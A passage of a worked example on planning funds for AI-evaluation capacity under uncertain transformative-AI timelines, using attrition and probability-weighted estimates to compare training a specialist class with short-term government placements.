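The specialists in the last row finish their training in December 2027. Suppose each needs three years of work before leading a difficult evaluation, and 10% of those remaining leave the field every year. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, none of them will be ready. If it arrives at the end of 2035, about 43 will still be in the field, with eight years of experience each.

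By the end of 2045, only about 15 specialists from a single large class will remain, so training one such class is a poor milestone for the latest arrival date. A course that keeps producing ten specialists a year would be a better milestone, because it would replace the people who leave and could teach the skills evaluators will need by then.

The organisation doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, so it has to weight each column by its probability. If it gives 2028 a 50% chance, 2035 a 30% chance and 2045 a 20% chance, the class provides an expected 16 experienced specialists when transformative AI arrives (0.3 × 43 + 0.2 × 15). The same money might instead place ten experienced testers in government until the end of 2028. They would be available only if transformative AI arrived in 2028, so their expected number is five (0.5 × 10).

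Now suppose new evidence raises the chance of 2028 to 80% and lowers the others to 15% and 5%. The same class of students is then worth only about seven experienced specialists, so training them counts for less than half as much progress as before. The temporary placements are worth eight, and the organisation should probably spend its next grant on them.

The organisation shouldn't make this change after every new forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping long-term programmes as timelines shift is costly, and a training course that closes may lose teachers who won't come back. The organisation could decide in advance which events would justify an extra review, such as AI completing a software project of several weeks without help. It could also keep a smaller course running, because there would still be a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrived late enough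 for the graduates to be ready.
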